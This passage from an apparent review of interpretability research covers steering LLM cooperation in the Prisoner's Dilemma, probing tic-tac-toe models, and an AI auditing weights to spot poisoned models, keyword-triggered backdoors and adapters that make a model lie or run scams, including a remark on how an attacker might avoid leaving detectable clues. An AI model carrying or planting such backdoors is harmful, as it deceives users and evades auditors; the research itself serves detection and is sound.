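The experiments on controlling the choice are more convincing. The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing contrasting prompts, then set the activations' component along it to each of twenty values, at one layer and at the last position in the prompt. As the value rose from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent. Adding the direction at three layers could also make cooperation more or less likely, but adding too much of it made the text break down into repetition.

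The original direction controls the choice, and it seems to be special, since random directions had only erratic effects. But the researchers did not recover it when they repeated the procedure for finding it on three new sets of prompts. They got three directions that nearly matched one another and were almost at right angles to the original. Fixing the component along the new direction never raised the probability above 0.51.

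These interventions were also tested only on Llama-3-8B, which already defects in the ordinary game. They show that researchers can push a defecting model towards cooperation. To test whether the override makes the larger models cooperate, researchers would have to remove it from one of them and see whether it defects.

The researchers also varied the wording to find what triggers cooperation. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

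| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the name, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models respond to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", not to the game's name. Llama-3-8B, however, mostly defects only when it receives the name. Its late rise towards cooperation also disappears in the version with circles and squares.

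The paper concludes that the models depart from equilibrium play because a circuit triggered by certain words suppresses it, not because they lack competence. The results don't support the claim about competence. Removing the words stopped the automatic cooperation, but on 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, the best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42 per cent of games, and Llama-3-70B in none.

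### What language models learn from tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so researchers can again compute every correct answer. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to choose the best move. The trained models chose it in 27 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 to 8 per cent for untrained ones that had to use the same answer format.

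The best model improves on chance more when it has more legal moves to choose from. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scores 0.40 in positions with five or more legal moves and 0.30 in those with one or two. Its raw accuracy is higher in positions with one or two moves, at 83.1 per cent compared with 63.6 per cent, but a random legal move would also be right more often there, at 76.0 per cent compared with 39.2 per cent.

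Training improved play but made none of the tested concepts easier to decode, and no probe's score changed by more than 0.005. Before training, probes could already identify without error whose turn it was, the stage of the game and whether the board was legal. They were less accurate for board symmetries and for strategic situations, such as a threat the player must block. Training did change how prominent some of this information was. In the middle layers, the stage of the game became one of the main differences between positions.

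Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to use the information in the prompt better, and did not develop strategic concepts. Some of their behavioural results support this. When the prompt drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words, the best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent. On rotated or mirrored versions of a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57 per cent of the time.

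The probes are weaker evidence because they read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written out any reasoning. They will miss any threat the model works out in that reasoning. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this and add that they tested only a fixed list of concepts.

The researchers used patching to locate where the models turn the board into a move. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied the activations from one to the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs. It gave that move in 10 pairs without patching and in 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 changed nothing, although training had reorganised the activations most in the middle layers. Looking only for the largest change during training would therefore have pointed to the wrong layers.

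### Auditing a language model's weights

If a language model could find hidden faults by reading weights, auditors could check a dangerous system without running it. Besides studying the game networks, Goworek and colleagues tested this on small language models. They gave Astra the weights as text files, with no way to run code, and asked it which of two models was poisoned, or which of two adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves) was malicious.

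| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a hidden trigger | 30 of 64 | 73% |

The poisoned models had 190 million weights and produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Even when Astra picked the right model, it never identified the keyword or described its effect. It also never worked out what the malicious adapters did.

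Astra's perfect score relied on a side effect of the poisoning. Some special symbols in a model's vocabulary almost never occur in ordinary text. Their input weights still looked random in the clean model, but training had changed them in the poisoned one. Astra took these symbols to be the trigger. They probably entered the training data through the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary.

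This is the same kind of clue as the blank squares in the game networks. An attacker who made the gibberish from common words only would probably leave no such clue. Finding the clue doesn't require a leading model. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B picked out the same poisoned model in 23 of 28 completed attempts, but did no better than chance on the malicious adapters.

The result for malicious adapters is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers made only two malicious adapters and two harmless ones, so the 32 answers aren't independent. Astra may have noticed a difference between those particular adapters that has nothing to do with malice. It also knew in every test that one of the two was bad. An auditor with a single model and no clean copy would have a harder task.

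### What carries over and what doesn't

Probes and interventions work on large networks because they require only access to the activations. Controls matter more in large networks because researchers can't test an interpretation on every input to find out whether it is wrong. If Jenner and colleagues had patched only the third move's square, they would have found a large effect without knowing whether other squares mattered as much.

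Exhaustive checking isn't practical for larger systems. In 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent can produce about 2 × 10¹⁵ histories, and a language model's prompt can describe each one in countless ways. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that renaming the moves changed how all four of their models played, so testing every history in one wording still wouldn't show what a model does in another.

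Exact answers are available for only some larger systems. Chess puzzles have them because their positions are chosen to have one clear best line, but most positions in a game have no such line. For language models, researchers often use summary scores instead, which can hide important differences. In matching pennies, for example, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found pairs of models whose move frequencies matched the equilibrium exactly, even though one player won every round.

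Larger systems also have labelled inputs to some extent. Jenner and colleagues knew where to look because each of Leela's activations belongs to a square. A language model's input weights belong to known words or symbols, which is how Astra found its clue. Deeper in a language model, activations at one position mix information from all the text before it, so a researcher can no longer tell from the position what they represent.

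Barez, who suggested an explanation for Astra's ability, also wrote, with Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms. They write that people still don't understand how neural networks work and can't reliably control them. By mid-2024, researchers could extract separate features from the activations of models with billions of weights. But Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. They list scale and incomplete explanations among the open problems, and false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

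### Are toy games good practice?

The main argument for studying small games is that a bad method can fail visibly. Nagar and Tan chose tic-tac-toe because they could list every position and separate simple features, such as whose turn it is, from strategic ones. A probe can detect an opponent perfectly from just a count of defections, and a researcher who has seen this will trust a perfect probe result on Llama-3-8B less.

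Methods have also moved from small networks to large ones. Barez and colleagues point out that current work on circuits in language models resembles research from the 1990s that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. Researchers can also test their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they already know, such as the transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from programs. Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by language models could add more varied test cases, since each comes with a description of its units. They caution that researchers would still have to show that such networks are relevant to ordinary trained ones.

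The argument against is that small games lack the features that make large systems hard to read. In Leela, one mechanism can override another, but the one-unit grim player has only one. A network that receives the opponent's last move as a number can't react to the word "cooperate". Practice on such networks wouldn't prepare a researcher for either problem. Games may also reward tidy algorithms more than other tasks do. Jenner and colleagues note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and that their results don't support immediate conclusions about language models. Work on toy networks also takes time away from the systems people use, and Barez and colleagues list this kind of trade-off among the risks of the whole field.

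Small games are better for discovering how a method can mislead than for predicting how well it will work on larger systems. A method that fails on a small network may still work on a larger one. Editing the internal representation of the board didn't control the moves of a one-layer Othello network, but it did in deeper ones.

One compromise is to plant a known fault in a large model. Goworek and colleagues couldn't say how their 190-million-weight models work, but they knew exactly which keyword they had planted and what it did, so they had one question with a certain answer. Repeating the test with the same fault in models of increasing size would show the size at which each method stops finding it.
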